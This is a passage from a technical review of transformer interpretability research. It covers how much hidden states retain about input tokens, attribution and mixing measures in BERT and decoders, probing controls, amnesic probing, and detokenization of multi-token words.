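Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits. One state can therefore hold at most about 3,860 arbitrary tokens. There are more possible 4,000-token prompts than possible states, so some of these prompts must share a state. The model accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens, far beyond this limit.

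The theorem is still correct, because a real number can have infinitely many digits and so has no such limit. But its conclusion can't hold for all long prompts on an actual computer. For shorter prompts, counting alone can't settle whether collisions occur.

Natural text needs fewer bits than arbitrary tokens because much of it is predictable. If a good compressor needed 3 bits per token, 65,536 bits would be enough for about 21,800 tokens. A transformer may not store text this efficiently, since its training rewards useful predictions rather than compact storage.

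*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) presents the same calculation for a vector of 2,048 numbers, which could hold about 1,931 tokens. In the paper's experiment, gradient descent adjusted a single input vector until a language model with fixed weights could reproduce a chosen text from it. The longest text recovered nearly perfectly had 1,568 tokens. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) reports that the limit depends on the model reconstructing the text as well as on the size of the vector.

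These vectors were optimised to make a model repeat a text. The hidden state a model computes when it reads a prompt serves other purposes, so the 1,568-token figure doesn't estimate how much of the prompt could be recovered from it.

The capacity limit affects SIPIT differently because SIPIT uses a separate hidden state to recover each token. At each position, it has already recovered the earlier tokens, so the state only has to distinguish about 128,000 candidates for the next one. That takes about 17 of the state's 65,536 bits.

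### Does injectivity support probing?

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that their theorem gives probing and causal analysis a sound foundation. They reason that if the last state determines the whole prompt, missing information can't be the reason a probe fails.

This is correct within the limits of precision, but less helpful than it sounds. Two states count as different even if they differ only in the tenth decimal place of one number. Any property of the prompt, such as whether its fourth word is a verb, is then some function of the state, but that function may be too complicated for any practical probe to learn. An encrypted message similarly contains the whole text but is of little use without the key.

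The theorem also applies to untrained models with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing about verbs, yet its final state determines whether the fourth word was a verb. Injectivity therefore can't be evidence that a model has learned to represent a property. Researchers usually want to know whether the property is available in a simple form that later layers could use, and to find out, they still need to compare probes and test them on suitable controls.

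For the same reason, a failed probe is still informative, since it suggests that the property isn't present in a form this kind of probe can read. *Speculative Probing* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which probes on the last-position state performed worse than classifiers that could use the whole sequence. By the theorem, the last state should in principle have contained everything needed, so the gap more likely reflects how hard the information was to extract.

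The theorem is even less helpful for causal analysis. It implies that changing any token in a prompt, even a comma, almost surely changes the final state, so a change in the state doesn't show that the token influenced the answer.

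## How much of a hidden state comes from its own word?

By the last layer of BERT-Base, a word typically accounts for about 11% of the hidden state at its own position, according to a gradient-based measure from Brunner and colleagues. Kobayashi and colleagues compared the lengths of vectors instead, and their figures imply that about 81% of the result of a single attention step comes from the position itself. The percentages differ partly because BERT-Base has twelve such steps in a row, and partly because the two measures count different things as a contribution.

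### Hidden Token Attribution

Brunner and colleagues measure how far the hidden state $h_j^l$ would move if the input vector $x_i$ changed very slightly. They call this measure Hidden Token Attribution.

The first step is to take the gradient of the hidden state with respect to the input vector. Both vectors have 768 numbers in BERT-Base, so the gradient is a table of 768 × 768 numbers, one for the effect of each input number on each output number. The second step reduces the table to a single number, its norm, which is large if the hidden state is sensitive to that token. The last step divides this norm by the sum of the norms for all input tokens:

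$$c_{i,j}^l = \frac{\lVert \partial h_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert_2}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert_2}$$

The shares for one hidden state add up to 1, and $c_{j,j}^l$ is the share that comes from the token at the same position. The calculation doesn't use the model's output, so it works on BERT without fine-tuning.

Suppose a three-token input gives a norm of 2 for a hidden state's own token, and norms of 5 and 13 for the other two. The own token's share is 2 out of 20, so 10% of the hidden state's total sensitivity to small changes is to its own token. The share doesn't measure how much of the vector the token occupies, or how much information about the token has been lost. If the other two norms doubled, the share would drop to about 5%, even though the hidden state would respond to its own token exactly as before.

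Taking the norm also discards the sign of each effect. Two tokens can both have large shares while pushing the vector in opposite directions.

### Own-word shares in BERT

Brunner and colleagues applied the measure to the MRPC sentence pairs that they had used for their token identifiability test:

| After layer | Median share of own token | Hidden states with a different token as largest contributor |
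|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The inputs have 58 tokens on average, so an equal split would give each token 1.7% of a hidden state. At the last layer, a typical word still contributes about six times that much to its own hidden state. The other 57 tokens share the remaining 89.3%, an average of 1.6% each. A word can therefore supply only a tenth of its own hidden state and still be the largest single contributor, as it was for 70% of the states in the last layer.

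Brunner and colleagues say that strong mixing starts from layer three. That fits the last column of the table, since a hidden state's own token was always the largest contributor up to that point. But the token's median share falls most in the first layer, from 100% to 30.6%, and by only another 20 points over the other eleven layers combined.

The share also depends on the type of word. From layer 4 onwards, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs kept more of their own input than determiners, prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions did. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) offers a possible reason. It suggests that common or vague words carry little information of their own, so they need to absorb more from their context before they can contribute to the output.

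### Which other words contribute?

Most of the context in a hidden state comes from nearby tokens. In BERT's first, middle and last layers, the tokens right next to a position contributed more than those further away. BERT must have learned this pattern from its training text, because attention can reach every position equally easily.

Distant words contribute more to a hidden state in later layers than in earlier ones. Brunner and colleagues grouped the other tokens by distance and found the layers where each group contributed most. Immediate neighbours made their largest contribution in the first layers, and tokens more than ten places away made theirs in the deepest. The analysis compares each group only with itself across layers, so it doesn't mean that distant words outweigh close ones in the deepest layers.

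Individual words can differ from the average. In the sentence about the pie business that doesn't fit a company's growth strategy, "fit" took context from its neighbours in the early layers. Towards the last layers, it took context from its object, "strategy", and from the other "fit" in the paired sentence. The word "long", from "long-term", took most of its context from "term" and little from the hyphen between them.

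The CLS position, at the start of the input, is an exception. Its context came mainly from around the separator token between the two sentences, about 30 places away, and the tokens immediately before and after the separator contributed most. Brunner and colleagues attribute this to BERT's training to judge whether one sentence follows another.

A comparison by Kobayashi and colleagues gives this explanation some support. In most BERT models they tested, CLS took in the most context in the last layer or the one before it. In RoBERTa, a similar model trained without the sentence task, CLS took in the most context in the first layer. But the same was true of BERT-large, so the training task can't be the only cause.

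### Problems with the gradient measure

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, but replacing one word with another is a large change. Suppose some feature of a hidden state works like a switch, $1/(1 + e^{-20(x - 0.5)})$, and the input $x$ is currently 1. Moving $x$ to 0 takes the feature from almost 1 to almost 0, but the gradient at $x = 1$ is only about 0.0009, so it greatly understates how much the input matters.

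Another objection is that the gradient ignores the size of what a token supplied. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, make this point with a weighted sum. If $h = 0.2a + 0.8b$, the gradients are 0.2 and 0.8 whatever $a$ and $b$ are, so the shares are always 20% and 80%. But if $a$ has length 10 and $b$ has length 1, $a$ added a vector of length 2 and $b$ added one of length 0.8. Measured by length, the shares are 71% and 29%.

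The error should be much smaller in BERT than in this example, because normalisation keeps the incoming vectors at similar lengths. Unlike an attention weight, the gradient also depends on how the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ stretch or shrink a vector.

The length of the input matters too. Brunner and colleagues repeated the measurement on CoLA, whose sentences average 11 tokens, and found that each hidden state's own token contributed a slightly larger share. With 11 tokens, an equal split gives each one 9%, so even a 15% share would be less than twice the equal split, compared with six times for MRPC. This makes both the raw share and its ratio to an equal split hard to compare between texts of different lengths.

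In CoLA, the largest contributor to a hidden state was a token other than its own slightly more often than in MRPC. Brunner and colleagues also attribute this to CoLA's shorter sentences, but with fewer other tokens in the input, a word should be the largest contributor to its own hidden state more often. The special tokens may explain the result, since CLS and the separator make up about a fifth of an 11-token input and contribute much less to their own hidden states from around layer 4.

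### Measuring vector lengths instead

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed norm-based analysis, which measures the vectors a head adds together. Each position $j$ supplies the vector $\alpha_{ij} f(h_j)$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f$ applies $W_V$ and $W_O$, including any bias terms. The length of this vector is the position's contribution.

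Many heads in BERT give the separator token a very large attention weight, but its transformed vector $f(h_j)$ tends to be short in those heads, so it adds little. Earlier researchers had guessed that attending to the separator is a way for a head to do almost nothing, and the short vectors support that guess.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure by training a German-to-English translation model and using its attention to guess which German word each English word came from. In the best layer, choosing the German word with the largest attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8% against human alignments, while choosing the one with the longest vector gave 25.0%.

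Their 2021 paper extended the analysis to the residual connection and normalisation. Normalisation divides the whole sum by its standard deviation, and once the model has run, that is just a known number. One can therefore divide each part of the sum by it separately, without any approximation. This splits the result of an attention step into a part from the position's own incoming vector, $u_i^{\text{own}}$, and a part from all the others, $u_i^{\text{context}}$. The mixing ratio is

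$$r_i = \frac{\lVert u_i^{\text{context}} \rVert}{\lVert u_i^{\text{context}} \rVert + \lVert u_i^{\text{own}} \rVert}$$

The own part includes both the residual vector and whatever attention the position pays to itself.

In BERT-Base, the residual connection accounts for most of the drop in the context's share from 97.1%, measured by attention weights, to 18.8%. Switching to vector lengths lowers the share only to 85.2%, while adding the residual connection lowers it to 22.3%.

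The average varied little with input length, staying between 18.3% and 18.8% on four datasets whose average lengths ranged from 21 to 122 tokens. Across 25 BERT-Base models trained from different random starting points, it averaged 17.5%. Models with fewer layers mix more in each layer, with averages ranging from 14.9% for BERT-large, which has 24 layers, to 37.3% for BERT-tiny, which has two.

Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the low ratio partly to the matrices in the attention heads, which shorten vectors. They estimate that BERT-Base's attention matrices shrink a random vector to 88% of its original length. Such shrinking can't be the main reason in every model, because the same estimate for RoBERTa-base is 130%, but its mixing ratio is only 16.2%. Attending to tokens with short vectors also helps keep the ratio low, as does averaging, because vectors that point in different directions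 partly cancel when a head adds them.

The ratio was higher in early layers than in late ones, which agrees with the early drop in Brunner and colleagues' figures. In the middle and later layers, it was 19–30% at positions holding BERT's mask symbol, compared with 15–20% overall. This makes sense because the model has to fill in the masked words from context.

In BERT-base, common words also had higher mixing ratios than rare ones, as the 2026 hypothesis about uninformative words would predict. The relationship was stronger in BERT-large, absent in BERT-medium, and reversed in the three smallest models, so perhaps only larger models learn it.

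### How mixing builds up over twelve layers

A position that keeps 81.2% of its own vector in each attention step loses most of its original content over twelve of them. The part that never leaves the position shrinks to

$$0.812^{12} \approx 0.08$$

or 8%. Some of the word also travels to other positions and comes back in a later layer. If each position drew equally on the other 57 tokens in a 58-token input, these detours would raise the total to about 9%.

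*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) accounts for such indirect paths by multiplying together the tables of contributions from all layers. This step comes from Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout.

The part of a hidden state that never leaves its own word's position depends heavily on the amount of mixing per layer. If the context supplied 48.6% at each layer, as it does with equal weights on attention and the residual connection, that part would be only 0.03% after twelve layers.

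The agreement between a result of 8% or 9% and Brunner and colleagues' 10.7% is partly luck, because the two measures differ widely after the first layer. Brunner and colleagues put the median share from a token's own word at 30.6% there, while in Kobayashi and colleagues' Wikipedia sample, even the most heavily mixed vector in any layer got 38.7% from its own position.

One reason for the gap is that Hidden Token Attribution takes a norm for each token and then sums the norms, while the mixing ratio sums the context vectors first and then takes the norm of the result. Suppose 50 other tokens each add a vector of norm 1, all in unrelated directions. The sum of these vectors has a norm of only about 7, the square root of 50. If the token's own vector also has norm 7, the mixing ratio is 50%. Summing the 50 norms separately would put the token's own share at 7 out of 57, or 12%. Ferrando, Gállego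 and Costa-jussà found that the transformed vectors in the first layers point in nearly unrelated directions, so this difference probably accounts for a good part of the gap.

The gradient also covers more of the model. It includes the feed-forward step, which the mixing ratio leaves out, and it accounts for changes in the attention weights when a token changes, whereas in the mixing ratio those weights are held fixed.

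The mixing ratio seems better for judging how far one attention step moves a vector. Hidden Token Attribution is more useful for finding which input tokens a late hidden state is sensitive to, since it follows every path through the model. But the mixing ratio measures only the lengths of vectors and ignores their directions, so Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà judge each token's vector by how close it lies to the final sum.

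### Decoders

In a decoder, the share of a hidden state that comes from its own token depends heavily on position. The first token can't draw on any other, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, so its hidden state comes entirely from itself in every layer. If each hidden state drew equally on all the tokens available to it, a token's own share would be 50% at the second position and 0.1% at the thousandth. A single average for a whole text would therefore be hard to interpret.

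Repeating Brunner and colleagues' measurement on a large decoder would also take a lot of compute. The full gradient table requires one backward pass through the model for every number in the hidden state, or 4,096 passes for each state of Llama-3.1-8B. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) needs only one pass because it measures how each input token affects the final state in one chosen direction, such as the direction that makes a particular next word more likely. However, this gives the token's effect on one feature of the prediction rather than its share of the whole vector.

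*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) comes closest to a direct measurement, although for an old model, GPT-2 Medium. It splits each hidden state into the original token embedding and everything else. The embedding stays about 3.1 long, while the rest grows from 6.3 at layer 1 to 9.7 at layer 23. By length, the embedding's share falls from 33% to 24%.

These percentages aren't comparable with the 10.7% for BERT. The second part, which the paper calls "context", appears to contain everything the layers have added, including what the feed-forward steps computed from the token itself. A large second part could therefore reflect a lot of processing of the word rather than mixing with other words. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) has the same problem. It compares the length of each layer's additions with that of the existing vector in Llama 3.1 70B, without separating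 what came from the word itself from what came from its neighbours.

In GPT-2, the added part points partly against the token embedding, with a cosine of about −0.35. If that figure holds at layer 23, the added part contributes $9.7 \times (-0.35) \approx -3.4$ along the embedding's direction, slightly more than enough to cancel the embedding's own 3.1. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* interprets this as the model overwriting the token's identity. That is possible, but if all the embeddings share a component, the later layers could be removing that component instead of the part that distinguishes one token from another.

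Some evidence suggests that decoders also limit mixing, much as BERT does. Many of them give much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps the model avoid mixing its tokens too much. If so, the first token has a role similar to that of BERT's separator.

The spread from local to distant context seems to occur in Llama 3.2-1B as well. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the entropy of the model's hidden states, roughly how much information they can carry, as the preceding text gets longer. The entropy rises and then levels off, which takes more text in deeper layers. The paper concludes that early layers work with a short stretch of context and later layers with a longer one. But we can't tell from entropy which words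 the information came from, so this is weaker evidence than Brunner and colleagues' token-by-token shares.

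## How can a word be recoverable when it contributes so little?

A decoder can find a word in a hidden state if the word's part of the vector is distinctive enough, even if that part is small. This is how a trained map could identify 93% of tokens from BERT's last layer, although a typical token accounted for only 10.7% of the state at its own position. Brunner and colleagues called this a "seeming contradiction". They suspected that the geometry of the hidden states might explain it, but left the question to future research.

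### Finding a small share

Suppose a hidden state is a weighted sum of 58 word vectors, matching the average length of Brunner and colleagues' inputs. The position's own word has a weight of 0.107, and the other 57 words share the rest equally, at 0.0157 each:

$$h = 0.107\,x_{\text{own}} + 0.0157\sum_{k=1}^{57} x_k$$

Suppose also that each vector has 768 dimensions, a length of 1 and a random direction. The lookup takes the dot product of $h$ with each of the 58 vectors and picks the word with the highest score.

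The dot product of a unit vector with itself is 1, so the own word adds 0.107 to its own score. The dot product of two different random vectors is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036. The other 57 words therefore add only noise to the score, and because their overlaps are as often negative as positive, they mostly cancel. The noise has a standard deviation of

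$$0.0157 \times \sqrt{57} \times 0.036 \approx 0.004$$

The own word's score of 0.107 is about 25 times larger. Every other word in the sentence scores around 0.016, give or take 0.006, so the lookup would almost never fail. It would even work with BERT's full vocabulary, since the highest-scoring of 30,000 random vectors from outside the sentence would reach only about 0.024.

The other words together have 89.3% of the weight, but it is spread over 57 unrelated directions. Even if the weight of the position's own word fell to 4%, the lookup would still be right about 99% of the time. With 10 dimensions instead of 768, however, chance overlaps would be almost nine times larger, and the lookup would often return the wrong word.

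Unlike random vectors, real embeddings of related words tend to be similar, and BERT adds the same segment vector to every token in a passage. A component that all the vectors share has little effect on which word scores highest, because it raises every score equally. Similar words are harder to tell apart. If the own word's vector has an overlap of 0.9 with that of another word in the sentence, the gap between their scores shrinks from about 0.091 to 0.009. But the noise affects two similar vectors in nearly the same way, so the noise in the gap also shrinks, to about 0.002. Repetition is a bigger problem, because a word that occurs seven times elsewhere in the input would have a combined weight of 0.11 and would outscore the own word.

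The weights are also a simplification, because the 10.7% measures sensitivity rather than a weight in a sum. If BERT's last hidden states were sums of this kind, the untrained lookup should have found nearly every token, but its success rate fell steadily after layer 4. So the example shows that a small share can be enough to recover a token, but it doesn't explain why the decoder needed training.

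### When another word contributes more

In BERT's last two layers, a token other than the original one contributed most to 30% of the hidden states. The trained map got only 7% of tokens wrong at layer 12, so it recovered the original token in at least 23% of the states even though another token had contributed more. This would almost never happen in the weighted-sum example, because the word with the largest weight would get the highest score.

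The likely explanation is that words reach a position by different routes. The position's own word arrives unchanged through the residual connection, while a head's matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ change the vectors of other words in a consistent way. A trained map can learn to detect that change and remove it.

Suppose vectors have four numbers, with "Paris" as (1, 0, 0, 0) and "France" as (0, 1, 0, 0). An attention head copies the first two numbers of any word it brings in to the last two places, so "France" arrives at other positions as (0, 1, 0, 1). At the position of "Paris", the residual connection supplies "Paris" with a weight of 0.4 and the head supplies "France" with a weight of 0.6:

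$$0.4\,(1, 0, 0, 0) + 0.6\,(0, 1, 0, 1) = (0.4,\ 0.6,\ 0,\ 0.6)$$

A plain lookup gives "Paris" a score of 0.4 and "France" a score of 0.6, so it returns the wrong word. But a linear map can subtract the third number from the first and the fourth from the second, leaving (0.4, 0), which points to "Paris". The same map works for every word, and it would still work if "Paris" had a weight of only 0.04.

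BERT's heads don't leave such a neat marker, but each head's output lies within a space of at most 64 dimensions because its value vectors have 64 numbers. A map that discarded those dimensions would remove everything the head had added, while a randomly oriented own-word vector would lose only about 8% of its squared length. This wouldn't work for a whole layer, since 12 heads of 64 dimensions could together fill all 768, so a trained map has to rely on what the heads usually add.

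The different routes could also explain why Brunner and colleagues recovered neighbouring tokens much less well. Only the position's own word arrives through the residual connection, so a map for recovering the next word has to separate it from more than fifty others that also came through attention.

Normalisation changes the vector on the residual route, but mostly in a way that is easy to undo. Subtracting the mean and applying the learned scale are the same linear operation for every word, and dividing by the standard deviation changes only the vector's length. After twelve layers, the part of a word that has stayed on the residual route is therefore its input vector multiplied by a fixed matrix and a single number. Another matrix can largely reverse the effect of the fixed matrix, and cosine distance ignores the change in length. That may be why a single linear map was enough for Brunner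 and colleagues, and why cosine distance gave better results than L2 distance.

They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that even an untrained lookup can usually match a hidden state to the state at the same position one layer earlier. Each layer changes the hidden state only a little, as one would expect if most of the vector came through the residual connection.

BERT's training also encourages it to keep the word. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) fed BERT unmasked text and found that its own output layer predicted the word already at each position 94% of the time. This test needs no new decoder, and it is harder than Brunner and colleagues' lookup because the output layer chooses from the full vocabulary.

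However, a residual connection doesn't guarantee that a word will stay readable. Llama models have residual connections too, but Feucht and colleagues' probes could no longer identify the current token at the ends of names.

### From recoverable to used

In the example with "Paris" and "France", suppose the next layer reads only the last two numbers of the vector, (0, 0.6). It then receives "France" and nothing about "Paris". The trained map still recovers "Paris" perfectly, but replacing "Paris" with another word at this position would not change what the next layer reads. The map also returns "Paris" whether the weight on "Paris" is 0.4 or 0.04.

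Recovering a word therefore shows that the hidden state retains information about it in a form that a particular decoder could learn to read. It doesn't show how much the word contributed to the hidden state or whether the word influenced the output.

A decoder's success also depends on its type, the examples it learns from and the answers it may give. These are choices made by researchers, not properties of the transformer.

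Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this dependence into the definition of information. They start with a family of decoders $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear classifiers. The usable information that a hidden state $X$ provides about a property $Y$ is the improvement in the best decoder's predictions when it can see $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\big] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

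Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that decoder $f$ assigns to the correct answer $y$ when given $x$, and $f[\varnothing](y)$ is the probability it assigns without any input.

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a classifier must tell whether they are equal. No linear classifier can do better than guessing, so the usable information for linear classifiers is 0 bits. A small network with a hidden layer can answer perfectly, so the usable information for such networks is 1 bit.

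Unlike ordinary mutual information, usable information can increase through processing. In Xu and colleagues' example, decrypting a text raises its usable information from almost nothing. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any new information. Such an increase could explain why Rizwan and colleagues' linear probes did worse in the middle layers than in some later ones.

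But usable doesn't mean used, since $\mathcal{V}$ contains many decoders that the transformer never runs.

### Controls for probes

Because hidden states preserve words so well, a probe can appear to find a grammatical property when it has only recognised the word. If "dog" is a noun in every training example, a probe that recognises "dog" can memorise the answer.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure how much a probe can memorise in this way. They give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always have tag 17, and train a probe to predict these tags. The random tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only learn them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

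They tested this on ELMo, an earlier language model that uses recurrent networks instead of a transformer. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the larger probe can do nearly as well on meaningless tags, its 97.3% is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random tags comes only from the probe. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, contrary to the paper's other tests. The objection seems partly right. A probe can learn random tags only if it can tell which word a hidden state belongs to, so high accuracy on them partly reflects how well the hidden states preserve the word.

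Hewitt and Liang's comparison of two ELMo layers fits this interpretation. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points vs. 26.0). They suggest that word identity may simply be easier to read from the first layer.

Researchers can design similar controls for position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. The control trains new probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. They must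 therefore have used information besides position. A similar control on BERT could help show how much position contributed to the 93%.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as evidence that the representation really encodes a property. The model may still not use that property, and amnesic probing tests whether it does. Elazar and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's last hidden states, then removed the directions the classifier relied on. They repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than always guessing the most common label, then passed the remaining vector to BERT's output layer.

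A linear probe was 85% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing this information hardly changed BERT's word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. A probe for detailed part-of-speech tags was only slightly more accurate, at 89.5%, but removing those tags cut BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%.

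The second result required removing 585 of the 768 dimensions. Removing the same number of random directions cut accuracy to 56.5%, so a large part of the drop would have happened whichever directions were removed. The phrase result is also limited, because Elazar and colleagues removed the information only right before the output layer. They suggest that BERT may already have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

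Their broader conclusion, that probe accuracy is a poor guide to importance, rests on only six properties, which are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. But the phrase result alone shows that a probe can easily extract information that a model's output layer does not use.

### Directions that predictions are sensitive to

Amnesic probing starts with a property researchers choose. In a May 2026 preprint, Bell instead looks for the directions in which small changes to a hidden state most affect the prediction, and compares them with the directions that separate one prompt from another.

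Bell takes the last-position hidden state from a middle layer, calculates the gradient of the model's prediction error for many prompts, and finds the 128 directions in which these gradients are strongest. The projection test then replaces the hidden state either with only its part in those 128 directions or with everything else, and runs the remaining layers. KL divergence measures how far the new prediction is from the original, with 0 meaning no change:

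| Model | Keeping only the 128 directions | Removing the 128 directions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.97 | 5.85 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 3.05 | 0.006 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.29 | 0.065 |

In Mistral-7B, the prediction hardly changed when Bell removed the 128 directions to which it was supposedly most sensitive. The other newer models gave similar results. The pattern reversed in GPT-2 Small, Large and XL, where removing those directions did more damage than keeping only them.

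Bell also combined the hidden states of two prompts in Mistral-7B. When the 128 directions came from the second prompt and the rest from the first, the most likely next token matched the first prompt's in 96% of cases. In the opposite combination, it matched the second prompt's in 52% of cases and the first's in only 12%. So a small change along a direction can have a strong effect even when that direction carries little of what the model needs for its prediction.

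Across ten models, the 128 directions accounted for roughly the same fraction of the distance between different prompts' hidden states as 128 random directions would. That fraction is $\sqrt{128/d}$ for vectors of $d$ numbers, or about 18% for Mistral-7B. The information that distinguishes prompts therefore seems to be spread widely through the hidden state, rather than concentrated in the directions to which the prediction is most sensitive.

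These results are much less certain for the largest models, as Bell acknowledges. For the three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, Bell estimated the directions from only 200 prompts. When Bell repeated the estimate on two separate sets of 200 prompts, the directions from the first set captured 99% of the gradient strength in that set but only 5–7% in the second. Random directions would capture about 3%. The value of 0.065 for Mistral-7B may therefore be low mostly because the model can do without 128 nearly arbitrary directions out of 4,096.

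For the smaller models, Bell used 2,000 prompts, which is still fewer than the 2,048 dimensions of TinyLlama's hidden states. Bell says that a reliable estimate needs many more prompts than dimensions. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so its estimate should be the most reliable of the three in the table, and it shows the opposite pattern. Keeping 128 random directions in GPT-2 Small as a control gave a KL divergence of 6.34, compared with 2.97 for the sensitive ones, so in this model the sensitive directions carry more of the prediction than random ones.

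## Where in the sequence does information about a word end up?

Information about a word often ends up at a later position than the word itself. In decoders, researchers have found the meaning of a word split into several tokens at its last token, facts about a named person or thing at the last token of the name, and the sentiment of a clause at the comma that follows it. The information that matters for the output may therefore be in the hidden state at a nearby comma rather than at the word itself.

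One reason is that a decoder can pass information only to later positions. When the model processes "Space", the text could still be about the Space Needle or a space station. "Needle" is the first position that can draw on both words, so it is the earliest place where the model could represent the building.

### Words made of several tokens

Language models receive many words in pieces that mean little by themselves. Llama-2-7b, for example, receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Combining the pieces into a representation of the whole word is called detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which the model received as "Libert" and "arian". *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes that detokenization is the first stage of processing in language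 models generally.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied where a model combines the pieces of a word by manually splitting words that Llama 2-7B normally receives as one token. They fed the model "poor" as "po" and "or", then compared the hidden state at "or" with the state the model computes for the intact word. At layer 30 of 32, the cosine similarity was 0.91, so the position that received "or" held almost the same vector as a position that had received "poor". Other splits did not produce such a close match. When the model received "error" as "err" and "or", the similarity was only 0.48.

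Busigin and Pinter then paired well-assembled words with badly assembled ones that had the same last token, such as "poor" and "error", and copied single components from the well-assembled word's run into the other run. Copying the attention output at the shared token in layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero) closed an average of 53% of the gap between the two words' states. After the copy, the state for "error" partly represented "poor". The same test on ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only 6.2% of the gap.

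For pairs with the same first token, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, because that output was nearly identical in both runs. Copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore seems to bring in a signal about the earlier token, which the feed-forward step combines with the token already there. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in twelve models, which still combined the information at the last token for words of up to six tokens.

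All these words also exist as single tokens, so the split versions would rarely have appeared in training. Words that are always split, such as "northeastern", have no single-token version for comparison, and the model may process their familiar pieces differently.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, fed models questions one character at a time. At each layer, they compared every hidden state with the model's input embeddings and listed the five best matches. Their recovery score is the percentage of the original tokens that appear in these lists. The score in the best layer ranged from 51.1% for Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions to 96.8% for Gemma-2-9B on another.

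The score counts a word found at any position, so it doesn't show that the word formed at its last character. When Yang and colleagues counted only matches within a word's own characters, the scores were only slightly lower, so most matches weren't from elsewhere in the sequence. But even within the word, a model might guess "France" after reading only "Franc".

Their test of attention is more informative. They asked a model for the capital of France, again one character at a time, and stopped the letters of "France" from attending to one another. The probability of "Paris" fell from 99.98% to 18%, and "Rome" and "Berlin" rose to 17% and 12%. The model still predicted a capital city, but it had largely lost the information about which country was named.

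The recovery score is a poor guide to how much accuracy different models lose on such input. On the ARC-Easy questions, Qwen2.5-7B had a recovery score of 53.8% and lost 2.3 percentage points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B scored 69.9% and lost 35.8 points. Qwen may store some words in a form that doesn't match its input embeddings.

### What happens to the original tokens?

Feucht and colleagues found that around layer 10 of Llama-2-7b's 32 layers, their linear probes became much worse at identifying both "Star" and "Wars" from the state at "Wars" in "Star Wars". They had expected that state to contain information about "Star". They call this effect token erasure, and suggest that the model overwrites the separate tokens while forming a representation of the whole name.

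Feucht and colleagues saw the drop at the ends of names in 5,063 factual prompts that the model completed correctly, and at the ends of about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia. Accuracy did not fall as sharply at the first and middle tokens of a name, which suggests that the drop did not occur simply because names are hard for the probes. When a name was one token long, the probes could almost always identify the token before it.

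"Erasure" is a slightly misleading name because tokens that are no longer easy to read may still be present. SIPIT can still reconstruct a whole prompt from a decoder's hidden states.

Feucht and colleagues also tried to use erasure to identify which token sequences a model treats as units. A sequence scores higher when its tokens become harder for probes to recover between layers 1 and 9, and lower when the same happens to tokens outside it. In "Cal", "g", "ary", for example, the pair "g", "ary" scores lower if "Cal" becomes harder to recover from the state at "g", because that suggests the unit begins earlier.

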